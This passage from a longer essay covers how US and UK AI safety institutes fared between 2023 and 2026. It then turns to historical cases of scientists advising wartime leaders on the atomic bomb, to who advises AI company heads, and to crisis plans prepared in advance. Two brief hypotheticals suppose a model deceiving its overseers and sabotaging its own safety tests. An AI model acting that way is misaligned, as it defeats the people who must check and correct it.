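A political appointee may brief the president, while a career official may be four levels down. Career jobs are also less secure in a new organization than in an old one, because few of its staff have long service, and new federal employees serve a probationary period during which managers can dismiss them fairly easily. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed many such employees across the government, including some at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American AI institute.

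### What Washington kept

The United States and Britain have each changed course on AI since 2023, and some things survived better than others.

| Change | People | Access to models | Methods | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order revoked, January 2025 | Biden's appointees left | Compulsory reports ended, voluntary testing went on | Technical guidance remained | Gone |
| US institute renamed, June 2025 | Director had left, some staff stayed | Kept | Kept, with more work on foreign models | Moved from safety to innovation and security |
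| US institute, 2026 | Two directors gone by July | Kept, under unpublished rules | Testing kept, publication stopped | Moving closer to the White House |
| UK taskforce becomes an institute, 2023–25 | Chair stayed | Kept | Kept, with tools released to the public | Narrowed to security |

President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and share their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That act is still in force, so a president could restore the reporting requirement within a day if somebody had the text ready. Departments kept the chief AI officers the order required because Trump's budget office wrote them into its own rules that April.

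The US AI Safety Institute survived the revocation because the order had not created it. In August 2024 it had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and in June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*, the new leadership refocused it on "innovation" over "safety". Yet that September both companies were still describing joint tests, and in one of them the center's researchers had found two unknown security flaws in an OpenAI agent. The agreements probably lasted because the companies got free testing by experts and the government, though it cared little for "safety", cared a good deal about security.

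The people at the top did not last nearly as long. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported the official account that the department changed its mind while he was still completing the hiring process. Straight Arrow says the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI director Chris Fall stepping down*, The Washington Post reported that the White House had only just realized he had worked there. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. The head of NIST then took over as acting director. In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but in November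 the post was still empty.

The administration also told the center to stop publishing assessments of leading models, according to a report relayed by Hsiao (2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing such models but did not release it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

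By October the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The White House planned to bring in three senior CAISSI officials, whose names have not been published. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said the move was needed because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

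ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that critics told the Associated Press politics might now influence the center's findings, while others expected the center to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right. Three technical experts inside the White House are more useful than many public reports to someone who believes that a few people will decide everything, but the center has become less useful to someone who agrees with Cotra that the public should see the evidence of an intelligence explosion.

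### What London kept

Britain announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and soon afterwards appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair. That June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had agreed to give the taskforce early or priority access to their models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour won power in July 2024, and in February 2025 the new government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit. Hogarth remained chair through all these changes.

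In May 2024 the British institute also released Inspect, its software for testing models, free for anyone to use. If a later minister closed the institute, other people would still have the software and could keep using its methods.

One reason for the continuity is that British ministers bring in only a hundred or so political advisers, while the civil servants stay. But the change of government was also a milder test than the American one, since Labour did not arrive wanting to undo what the Conservatives had built. The larger British budget helped too. ABC News put the American center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

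However, Britain controls much less than the United States does. Its institute can test an American model if the company agrees, but no British official can order Anthropic or OpenAI to stop a training run in the United States. A British post is more likely to last than one in Washington, but it is further from most of the decisions that would matter in a fast takeoff.

### A week of warnings about encryption

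In July 2026 Anthropic published details of two cryptographic weaknesses that its researchers had found with an AI model. Neither affected any system in use, according to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Anthropic disclosed less about a more serious discovery that December. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

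*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reconstructs the confusing order in which the public learned of this. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards. Outside cryptographers called the attack impractical, and it later proved to be a separate matter. On Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA) called for faster upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies plunged. On Saturday the companies and Clayton issued coordinated statements to calm the public.

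The officials who spoke in public came from security and intelligence. Caputo and colleagues do not mention CAISSI in their account, although its job is to test what advanced models can do. Its staff may have advised the White House cyber office, since Cairncross runs that office and was already helping to manage CAISSI, but nothing public confirms this. The companies did not name the officials they consulted. The record doesn't show who took the first call, or whether the government asked the companies to hold back anything they wanted to publish.

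The preparation that clearly mattered began much earlier, in 2016, when NIST opened a public competition under President Obama for encryption that could resist quantum computers. NIST published the first finished standards in August 2024. The new weaknesses do not affect those standards, so the NSA could tell everyone what to switch to. The career officials and outside cryptographers who spent eight years on this didn't need to know who would be in office in December 2026. This is good evidence against the claim that only access to leaders will last. But the encryption work had an unusually clear goal, and no comparable standard exists for deciding when a company should halt a training run.

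The episode also makes it less clear what to conclude from June, when Anthropic supposedly lost its models because of bad relations with the administration. Less than six months later, the company was consulting closely with the same administration. Somebody may have patiently repaired the relationship, but it seems at least as likely that the government listened to Anthropic, and to OpenAI, because they had information it badly needed.

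### Shenzhen

Even less is on record about the talks between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, and that, according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

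After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Earlier, under Biden, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led an American delegation to talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In its written account of a meeting between Biden and Xi that November, the White House said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

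No public document connects the 2024 work to what Bessent described two years later. Chhabra left government and joined Anthropic. Bessent had led trade negotiations with China, so Treasury officials may have prepared the wording. If so, someone hoping to advise on military AI should have been talking to people who normally deal with tariffs. It is also unclear whether anyone prepared the wording, since two leaders can agree to a sentence like that in conversation.

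Unwritten agreements also don't last well. An official who takes office in 2029 will be able to look up what Biden and Xi agreed about nuclear weapons, but may have to ask someone who was there to find out exactly what Trump and Xi agreed about other military decisions.

### The funded fellows

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, mainly through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Some worked for legislators who were writing AI policy. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms such as biased software. They also feared the fellows would favour licensing rules that protected the leading companies, to which Open Philanthropy had ties.

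Horizon replied that it took no policy positions and did not direct the fellows' work, and that the host offices chose whom to accept. Defenders pointed out that scientific societies have placed fellows in Congress since 1973. Another example emerged in December 2023, when Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for a different group of AI fellows there.

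These replies largely answer the charge that the arrangement was improper, but they do less to show that it was wise. Placing the fellows was a weak investment if they had little sway over policy, and if they had a lot, people were right to ask who was paying. The best defence is that the fellows supplied technical knowledge that Congress lacked, and would have done so whatever their funders believed. That is plausible, but hard to show for any particular office.

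Officials with links to effective altruism continued to face suspicion. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, partly because of his links to the movement. He became head of AI safety at the institute the following month. Two years later, by most accounts, Burns lost the directorship because of similar connections. The fellowships do not fully explain that, since the administration also had a quarrel with Anthropic. But a network that places many people in government gives opponents an easy way to identify them, and one hostile administration can then remove them all at once. Placing many allies who share a former employer therefore spreads the risk less than it appears to.

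### Advice and loyalty

Another objection is that technical staff advise but rarely decide. CAISSI's researchers, for example, could not keep their own reports public. Defenders of technical posts can answer that in a fast takeoff, advice might determine the decision. Suppose a company tells the president that its model is deceiving its overseers, and a rival insists that this is a trick to slow everybody down. Someone who has tested both models will have more influence at that moment than most of the cabinet, but only if the government employs such a person. If one researcher costs $250,000 a year, CAISSI's whole allocation would pay for forty, with nothing left for computing power.

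The objection about loyalty is more fundamental. Officials work for the government that voters elected, and a movement that helps someone get a post has no right to direct what they do there. If a president decides to speed AI up, an official who thinks this reckless can argue against it, put the objection in writing, take it to Congress through lawful channels, or resign. Quietly delaying the work or hiding a test result would substitute the official's judgment for the voters'. It would also be foolish, because a president who suspects one adviser of serving somebody else will shut out that adviser's friends as well.

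This leaves less room for inside influence than its strongest supporters might like, though an honest adviser who understands the subject can still be very useful. It also helps people choose between kinds of post. Career staff who carried out Biden's order in 2024 had to work in 2025 for the president who revoked it. Someone who could not do that in good conscience would be better off as a political appointee, who can leave openly with the government they supported.

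## Being trusted by leaders before the crisis

A president can ignore an official who is both honest and right. Whether a leader follows advice in a crisis depends partly on trust, which an official doesn't gain by being appointed. Trust here means a leader's readiness to act on someone's advice when there is no time to check it.

Trust is easy to confuse with access and agreement. Access means only that the leader hears the advice, and agreement means that the adviser recommends what the leader already wants. The adviser may be pleased with the meeting in all three cases. To tell them apart, we would have to look at cases where a leader followed advice they disliked and couldn't check. These are rare, so even the adviser may not know whether they have trust, access or agreement.

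An example with invented numbers shows why people who expect a fast takeoff value trust so highly. Somebody tells a chief executive that the company's new model is sabotaging its own safety tests. Stopping the model for a week would cost $1 billion and ignoring a true warning would cost $20 billion, so stopping makes sense if the warning has more than a 5 percent chance of being true. A chief executive who thinks strangers with such warnings are right 2 percent of the time will keep the model running, but will stop it if the warning comes from somebody whose past alarms were right a third of the time. If the chief executive could take a week to investigate at no cost, it would matter little who gave the warning.

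A leader decides how far to trust an adviser from a record of correct predictions, kept secrets, and times the adviser admitted not knowing. That record usually takes years to build. In a crisis, the leader has less time to get to know anyone, and the newcomers asking for attention all have a reason to exaggerate. An adviser can lose trust much faster than they gained it. If only one of an adviser's forty alarms was justified, their alarms have been right 2.5 percent of the time, which is below the threshold. A suspected leak, or a suspicion that the adviser serves someone else, can do as much damage in a day.

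The best historical test is the making of the atomic bomb. Less than six years passed between the first warning and the first use, two leaders made most of the important choices in secret, and their advisers left memos. The comparison is imperfect because the bomb was a wartime government project and because AI, unlike a bomb, could do research on its successor.

### A letter from Einstein

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible. He had worked on the letter with Leo Szilárd, a refugee physicist who feared that Germany would build such a bomb first. Szilárd wanted Einstein's signature because Einstein was famous and already knew the Roosevelts, according to the FDR Library's *Found in the Archives* (2011).

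The person who delivered the letter may have mattered as much as Einstein's signature on it. Alexander Sachs, who had advised Roosevelt on economics for years, worried that the president would overlook the letter or misunderstand it. He held on to it until he could get a meeting, and on 11 October he read it aloud and added his own comments (Library of Congress, 2020). According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's history site, Szilárd and his colleagues saw the delay as a sign that Roosevelt didn't take the danger seriously.

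Germany had invaded Poland almost six weeks before the meeting. In the Nuclear Museum's account, Roosevelt summed up the request as "to see the Nazis don't blow us up", then called in his aide and said that it required action. Eight days later, Roosevelt (1939) wrote in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* that he had set up a board to investigate.

The new committee only recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments, and the first grant was $6,000. On the blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes this as a programme to find out whether bombs were worth worrying about, and says little happened until 1941. Einstein had gained access to Roosevelt, who largely agreed with him because he already saw Germany as dangerous. But the government didn't trust Einstein. According to The Spokesman-Review, it refused him a security clearance in July 1940,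 so he never worked on the project that his name had helped to start.

Einstein later regretted the letter. He said that if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb, he would have "never lifted a finger" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Virtual Tour*). By the time anyone knew Germany had failed, he had no say in what the Americans did with their bomb.

### Bush, Conant and the ten-minute meeting

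Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, did much more than Einstein to get the bomb built. His biographer G. Pascal Zachary said in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2020) that Bush reached Roosevelt by asking the president's uncle to introduce him. Bush was a Republican happy to work with a Democrat, and Zachary thinks his ability to keep secrets was important to Roosevelt.

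Before taking his plan to Roosevelt, Bush made an ally of Harry Hopkins, the president's closest adviser, and cleared the plan with the armed forces and the science agencies. He met Roosevelt in June 1940, with France about to fall, and got his approval in less than ten minutes, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The plan created a National Defense Research Committee under Bush, and Roosevelt put the committee in charge of the uranium work. James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, became the second most important official guiding that work, as OSTI notes.

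Bush had done most of the persuading before the ten-minute meeting, and a committee cost little, so the quick approval doesn't show instant trust. The larger requests came after he had been in the post for a while. On 9 October 1941 Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). In June 1942 Bush and Conant asked for a full production programme, and Roosevelt wrote "VB OK FDR" on the cover letter. This approval is the closest thing to pure trust in the story, because the programme was enormous and Roosevelt couldn't check the physics. Bush and Conant kept his confidence even though they had promised a bomb by early 1944, which was more than a year too soon.

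Bush protected his standing partly by hardly ever using it. The Army knew that he could take any dispute to the president but never did. If Roosevelt asked about something outside his field, Bush gave a quick answer and then consulted the best specialists he could find, so the president got their opinion as well as his. Wellerstein describes him persuading Roosevelt to approve an idea and then presenting it as the president's, because people could argue with Bush but not with the president. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project for the Army, said in a Nuclear Museum (1965) interview that Bush, and occasionally Hopkins, was the only channel to Roosevelt that he knew of.

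But Roosevelt trusted Bush on only some subjects. On 22 September 1944 the president called him to the White House without saying why. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, was in the room when Roosevelt began to describe how completely America would share its atomic work with Britain after the war. Bush (1944) recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that he was "very much embarrassed". He thought such a close partnership might badly damage relations with Russia, and he could hardly say so in front of Cherwell.

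The next day Bush wrote to Conant that the two of them were not the president's "normal advisers" on international relations, and that he greatly feared Roosevelt was acting without such advice. The letter, Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), proposed telling the normal advisers to insist on being heard. Bush had been in his post for four years, yet he had learned about a major commitment more or less by accident. Similarly, a chief executive could trust someone completely on testing models but give them no part in deciding whether to tell the government about those models.

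### Bohr meets both leaders

Roosevelt had called that meeting because he was worried about the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. Bohr had escaped from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943 and learned in London how far the bomb project had got. He thought that surprising the Soviet Union with the bomb would destroy its confidence in its allies. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the weapon before using it, so that talks on controlling it could begin while the countries were still on the same side.

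Bohr had excellent contacts, including Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Britain's part of the project, the British ambassador Lord Halifax, and Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice close to Roosevelt. *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (Aaserud, 2006) describes how Anderson and Halifax liked the idea but thought it was a bad time to back Bohr officially. He therefore relied on a chain of private introductions, much like the one in Kokotajlo's model of influence.

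Churchill saw Bohr on 16 May 1944, three weeks before D-Day. The president of the Royal Society had warned that Churchill might not understand Bohr's "inarticulate whisper". According to lectures by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer printed in The New York Review of Books, Churchill spent much of the time bickering with Cherwell, who had done nothing to prepare him for the meeting. DeGroot (2013) recounts in *Politics or physics?* that Churchill also asked whether Bohr was talking about "politics or physics". Bohr tried again in writing on 22 May (Bohr, 1944, *Bohr Letter to Churchill*), but Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

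Bohr's meeting with Roosevelt on 26 August went very well. Bohr later called it "a long conversation" in his *Open Letter to the United Nations*, and Roosevelt promised to take the ideas to Churchill. Just over three weeks later, at Roosevelt's house in Hyde Park, the two leaders initialled a memorandum that rejected telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control. Under the memorandum, the bomb might "perhaps, after mature consideration", be used against Japan. The leaders also agreed to make enquiries about Bohr and ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". The copy Churchill later supplied in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* is dated 18 September, with a marginal note correcting the date to the 19th. In a letter to Cherwell, Churchill wrote that Bohr "ought to be confined".

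The suspicion came mainly from a letter. Peter Kapitza, a Russian physicist and old friend, had invited Bohr to Moscow, and Bohr had taken care to write his refusal in close cooperation with the British secret service. He had also discussed the bomb with Frankfurter, who had no clearance. Cherwell and Bush vouched for Bohr at the White House within days, but by Oppenheimer's account the damage lasted. Bohr had no further communication with Roosevelt and never managed to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war.

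Oppenheimer thought the leaders had completely misunderstood the proposal, since Bohr wanted a private approach to Stalin and not an announcement to the world. A clearer speaker might have done better, though Anderson was clear, senior and responsible for the subject, and he also got nowhere when he asked Churchill to widen the discussion of atomic energy within the government. Churchill probably didn't want this advice from anyone. Roosevelt gave Bohr a friendly hearing, which Bohr mistook for agreement. Roosevelt is harder to read than Churchill, because he rarely explained himself. He may have been polite to Bohr and sincere with Churchill, or he may have changed his mind.

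Bohr's advice also might not have worked. Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the project, and Stalin might have accepted the news and built his own bomb just as fast. Bohr had more effect on the scientists at Los Alamos than on either leader. Restricted Data points out that his ideas appear plainly in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the 1946 American plan for international control that Oppenheimer helped write. The United Nations never agreed on the plan.

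### What Roosevelt's death undid

Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. His successor, Harry Truman, knew nothing about the bomb, so everybody who had spent years winning Roosevelt over had to start again. Bohr had finished a new memorandum in March, but Oppenheimer didn't know whether Roosevelt ever read it. Szilárd had again tried to reach Roosevelt through a letter from Einstein, as he had in 1939. Einstein wrote in March to introduce him, but the president died before they could meet. Truman's staff sent Szilárd to see James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who was unimpressed.

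Roosevelt's promises fared little better. The Hyde Park memorandum committed both countries to "full collaboration" after the war, but American officials had no authenticated text, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy. In 1946 Congress ended atomic cooperation with every other country, and Britain had no treaty with which to argue for an exemption (Ruane 2022). Churchill had spent years on his relationship with Roosevelt, but sixteen months after Roosevelt's death it did little to help Britain on this matter.

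People who held office stayed on under Truman. Stimson told him that the weapon existed, Bush briefed him on it, and both joined the committee that would advise him. Bush's office didn't preserve his influence for long, though. He proposed the agency that became the National Science Foundation, but Truman did not choose him to run it when it opened in 1950, although MIT News describes their earlier working relationship as good.

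### Two groups of scientists in June 1945

In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee, eight officials and scientists, including Bush and Conant, who would advise on the use of the bomb and on atomic policy afterwards. Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence made up its scientific panel. According to the Nuclear Museum, the panel was created partly to calm project scientists who disliked the idea of using the bomb.

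On 11 June seven of those scientists who worked in Chicago, including Szilárd, completed *The Franck Report* (1945), named after their chairman, the physicist James Franck. They opposed a surprise attack on Japan because it would make international control much harder to agree on afterwards, and they wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Franck took the report to Washington, but one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the secretary was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that the report left out the lives the bomb might save. The Nuclear Museum considers it uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report, and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) finds it unclear how much the administration discussed it.

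The scientific panel had no trouble getting its advice read. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (16 June 1945), its members wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also disclaimed any "special competence" in the political, social and military problems involved. Five days later the Interim Committee sided with the panel.

The trusted scientists may have prevailed over the untrusted ones only because they agreed with the committee, which had already recommended using the bomb without warning before the panel wrote anything. The panel's advice to inform America's allies, including Russia, before using the bomb was less welcome. According to Atomic Archive, the committee accepted that Truman should mention a new weapon. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman told Stalin in passing that he had a powerful new weapon, which Oppenheimer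 called "carrying casualness rather far", and the advice led to nothing more.

A seat on the committee wasn't enough either. Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the Navy, was one of its eight members. On 27 June he wrote a dissent asking that Japan be given some warning, but it didn't change the decision.

### Churchill and "the Prof"

Cherwell, who attended both Bohr's failed meeting and Bush's embarrassing one, was the most trusted scientific adviser of the war. He was an Oxford physicist, known as Frederick Lindemann until Churchill made him a lord in 1941. The two had met in 1921, and Churchill admired his courage as well as his mind. During the First World War, Lindemann had worked out how a pilot could recover from a tailspin, learned to fly, and twice put his aircraft into a spin to test the theory.

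In the 1930s, when Churchill was out of office and out of favour, Lindemann stayed at his house more often than anyone else outside the family. By the time Churchill became prime minister in May 1940, they had been friends for nineteen years. This is a strong example of trust won long before a crisis, but the friendship was real, and someone seeking only future influence in 1932 would probably have chosen a politician with better prospects.

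Churchill's friendship with Lindemann led to a good decision and a damaging one within a few months in 1941. During the war Lindemann sent Churchill more than 2,000 short explanations of technical matters, many in answer to the request "Prof 10 lines please". In August 1941 he condensed a secret report on whether an atomic bomb was possible, and Churchill backed a British project. That autumn Roosevelt offered to build the bomb jointly. Lindemann wanted Britain to have its own, so Churchill turned the offer down. Ruane writes that most of the government's other scientists thought Lindemann far too optimistic about this, but that Churchill didn't ask them. A year later Britain had to join the American project as a junior partner.

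The bombing dispute came next. On 30 March 1942 Lindemann (Lord Cherwell) calculated that British bombers could make about a third of Germany's population homeless by mid-1943. Sir Henry Tizard, a rival government scientist, and Patrick Blackett, the Navy's chief scientist, thought his figures five or six times too high. On 20 April Tizard told Lindemann that the policy could not be decisive before mid-1943 (*Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell*, 1942). Two days later Lindemann replied that even on Tizard's low figures the bombing would be catastrophic for Germany (*Letter, Lord Cherwell to Henry Tizard*, 1942). The bombing went ahead. In a 1960 lecture, the novelist and former wartime official C. P. Snow said that the postwar survey had found Lindemann's estimates ten times too high (*Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy*, The Harvard Crimson, 1960).

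Snow called this "court politics", meaning attempts to exert power through a man who has a concentration of it, and considered Lindemann and Churchill the purest example possible (quoted in The Washington Times, 2013). His definition fits a good part of the case for inside influence over AI.

Snow, who sympathised with the losing side, made the story tidier than it was. The air force had orders for area bombing by February 1942. A history published by the Government of Canada describes how it burned the old port of Lübeck on the night of 28 March. Lindemann had not yet sent his calculation. The air minister, Sinclair (1942), in *Minute, Sir Archibald Sinclair to Winston Churchill*, found the figures "simple, clear and convincing", though he attached conditions. Baker (1942), in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley*, compared Lindemann's estimate of the bombs required with one by a senior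 air force commander and found only slight differences. Langworth, in *Frederick Lindemann*, adds that Churchill had other scientific advisers and that Lindemann had brought several of his own critics to Churchill's attention. Lindemann probably gave the government a number to support a policy it already liked.

Even on this kinder account, Churchill relied on Lindemann because he was brave, loyal and good at explaining things, none of which makes an estimate of bomb damage more accurate. Lindemann had recently done excellent work on the same subject, showing that British raids were less than a third as effective as the Air Ministry claimed. Churchill had no good way of knowing that Lindemann would be badly wrong about future raids.

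Snow later argued that critics who focused on the personal quarrel had missed his main point (The Harvard Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics*). He thought that a single scientist with a leader's ear, surrounded by people who can't judge the science, is dangerous whoever it is. Some arithmetic supports him. If three independent advisers are each right 70 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 78 percent of the time, only modestly better than one adviser. But the three disagree 63 percent of the time, and the leader then learns that the question is open, which a single adviser's answer would never show.

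### What the successful advice had in common

Five of these attempts to advise a leader are similar enough to compare.

| Advice | Timing | Fit with the leader's aims | Adviser's office | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein and Sachs, 1939 | Weeks after war began | Good | None | Support uranium research | A small committee |
| Bush, 1940 | France about to fall | Good | Head of a research institution | Create one committee | Approved in minutes |
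| Lindemann, 1941 | Report had just shown a bomb was possible | Good | Prime minister's adviser | Back a bomb project | Approved |
| Bohr, 1944 | Just before D-Day, then before a summit | Poor | Consultant to the project | Approach Stalin, terms open | Rejected, adviser investigated |
| Franck, 1945 | After the committee had made up its mind | Poor | None in Washington | Demonstrate the bomb first | May never have reached Stimson |

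Fit with the leader's aims is the only column that completely separates the successes from the failures. Holding office helped, but Sachs succeeded without it in 1939, while Anderson and Bard held high office and failed. A concrete request also helped. Roosevelt could answer Bush by writing his initials, whereas Bohr was asking two tired men to imagine a negotiation that nobody had planned. But Franck's request was also concrete, and it failed. A crisis made leaders quicker to approve what they wanted and less patient with anything else.

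This is a problem for people who want the head of an AI company to trust them, because much of the advice they most want to give is unwelcome. Asking a company to stop for six months is closer to what Bohr asked for than to what Bush did. An adviser might do better by connecting a safety measure to something the leader already fears, such as a rival stealing the model. But an adviser who keeps reshaping the message to please the leader may lose their independence.

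Five cases can't support much more than that. They come from one war and two allied governments, and several people appear in more than one case. Historians study them because the bomb worked and changed the world, which makes the advice that led to it look wise or fateful. Nobody keeps a comparable list of the letters from worried scientists that Roosevelt never answered. The successful advisers also wanted to build a weapon, while the unsuccessful ones wanted restraint, so perhaps the cases show only that leaders at war favor weapons. The columns are also correlated, since leaders tend to give offices to people who share their aims.

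### Who advises the leaders of AI companies

Much of what people say about whom AI leaders listen to is gossip. A few of these relationships are publicly documented, some only because of a lawsuit.

In January 2025 Sam Altman published an essay about his dismissal from OpenAI and return in November 2023. He wrote that, of the many people who helped him, the investor Ron Conway and Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, stood out. Neither worked at OpenAI or specialised in AI safety, but both had known Altman for years through startups. This fits the idea that leaders in a crisis turn to people they already trust, and it suggests that those people may have little to do with the subject of the crisis. But Altman was trying to get his job back that week, and he might call different people about a dangerous model.

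As OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever helped remove Sam Altman as chief executive partly on the word of one colleague, Mira Murati. He testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had fully believed what she told him for his memo against Altman, had not checked some of it with the people concerned, and had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is. He had time to ask others, though nothing in his testimony shows that Murati was wrong.

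Shivon Zilis advised OpenAI while also working for Elon Musk. Messages disclosed in the same case show that in February 2018, as Musk was leaving OpenAI's board, she asked him whether to stay close and friendly with OpenAI to keep information flowing to him, and he said yes. She sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023, despite her obviously divided loyalty. Roosevelt and Churchill made the opposite mistake when they cut Bohr off over a divided loyalty he didn't have. An honest adviser has to accept the risk of being wrongly distrusted as Bohr was.

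The clearest case of a company taking on an outside safety adviser is Musk's AI company xAI, which listed Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser when it announced itself in July 2023. Two years later, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Hendrycks said publicly that the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a report the following month. xAI may have run the tests because of him, or it may have run them anyway. His title as adviser shows that he had access. Outsiders can't tell whether Musk would stop a training run on his word, and Hendrycks may not know either.

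## Plans prepared in advance

A written plan can reach a leader its author has never met. If an adviser loses the leader's trust or loses the job, somebody else can still present the plan. Having a plan ready also matters when time is short. A chief executive with two days to decide can't commission a study, so they choose among the options that people around them can already describe. A mediocre option with a draft order attached may then beat a better one that needs another month of work.

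### Friedman and Kingdon

The economist Milton Friedman gave this idea its best-known form in a 1982 preface, quoted in *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023). He thought "a tyranny of the status quo" kept governments from making big changes except in a crisis, when they would use whatever ideas were "lying around". He therefore wanted economists like him to have good alternatives ready, even if no politician would adopt them yet.

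Friedman's own career fits this fairly well. In 1953 he published a case for letting exchange rates float, and most rich countries did so in 1973, after the fixed-rate system had broken down. But he had also pressed the idea on Richard Nixon directly, so the essay was not his only influence. People also remember the successes of the strategy he described more easily than the ideas that went unused through one crisis after another. Bad ideas can be adopted in a crisis as easily as good ones. Critics such as the journalist Naomi Klein accuse Friedman's followers of using crises to push through policies that voters would have rejected in calmer times.

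In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews about health and transport in the late 1970s to study how Washington takes up new policies. He described three largely separate processes: officials notice problems, specialists work on solutions, and the political mood changes. A "policy window" opens when the three come together, for instance after a disaster or an election. It usually closes soon, so specialists need to have a solution ready when it opens.

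But Kingdon also found that someone has to connect the solution to the problem, typically an advocate who has spent years getting people used to the idea, and that advocate needs access to decision-makers. His work therefore supports preparing plans more than it supports leaving them for strangers to find. He studied ordinary public policy, though, which is very different from a secret decision inside a company.

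### The Treasury's "Break the Glass" memo

In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed over a weekend, and officials at the US Treasury decided they needed a plan in case things got worse. Two of them, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote more than a dozen drafts of a list of options. In April they and Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, presented it to Ben Bernanke, the head of the Federal Reserve. They called it "Break the Glass", after fire alarms that people use only in an emergency, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

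Swagel (2009) explains in *The Financial Crisis* that the memo had four options. The government could buy the bad mortgage assets that banks couldn't sell, or insure them. It could buy shares in the banks to give them capital (money that absorbs losses) directly. Or it could refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans so that fewer borrowers would default. Economists expected American financial firms to lose about $250 billion on mortgage securities, and those who wrote the memo had in mind a $500 billion fund.

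All four options needed a new law, but Paulson didn't ask Congress for one, for two reasons. The economy was still growing, and Swagel thought it "unimaginable" that Congress would agree. A refusal might also have set off the collapse that the plan was meant to prevent, as Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), three of Paulson's advisers, recall in *Bank Capital, Phase 1*.

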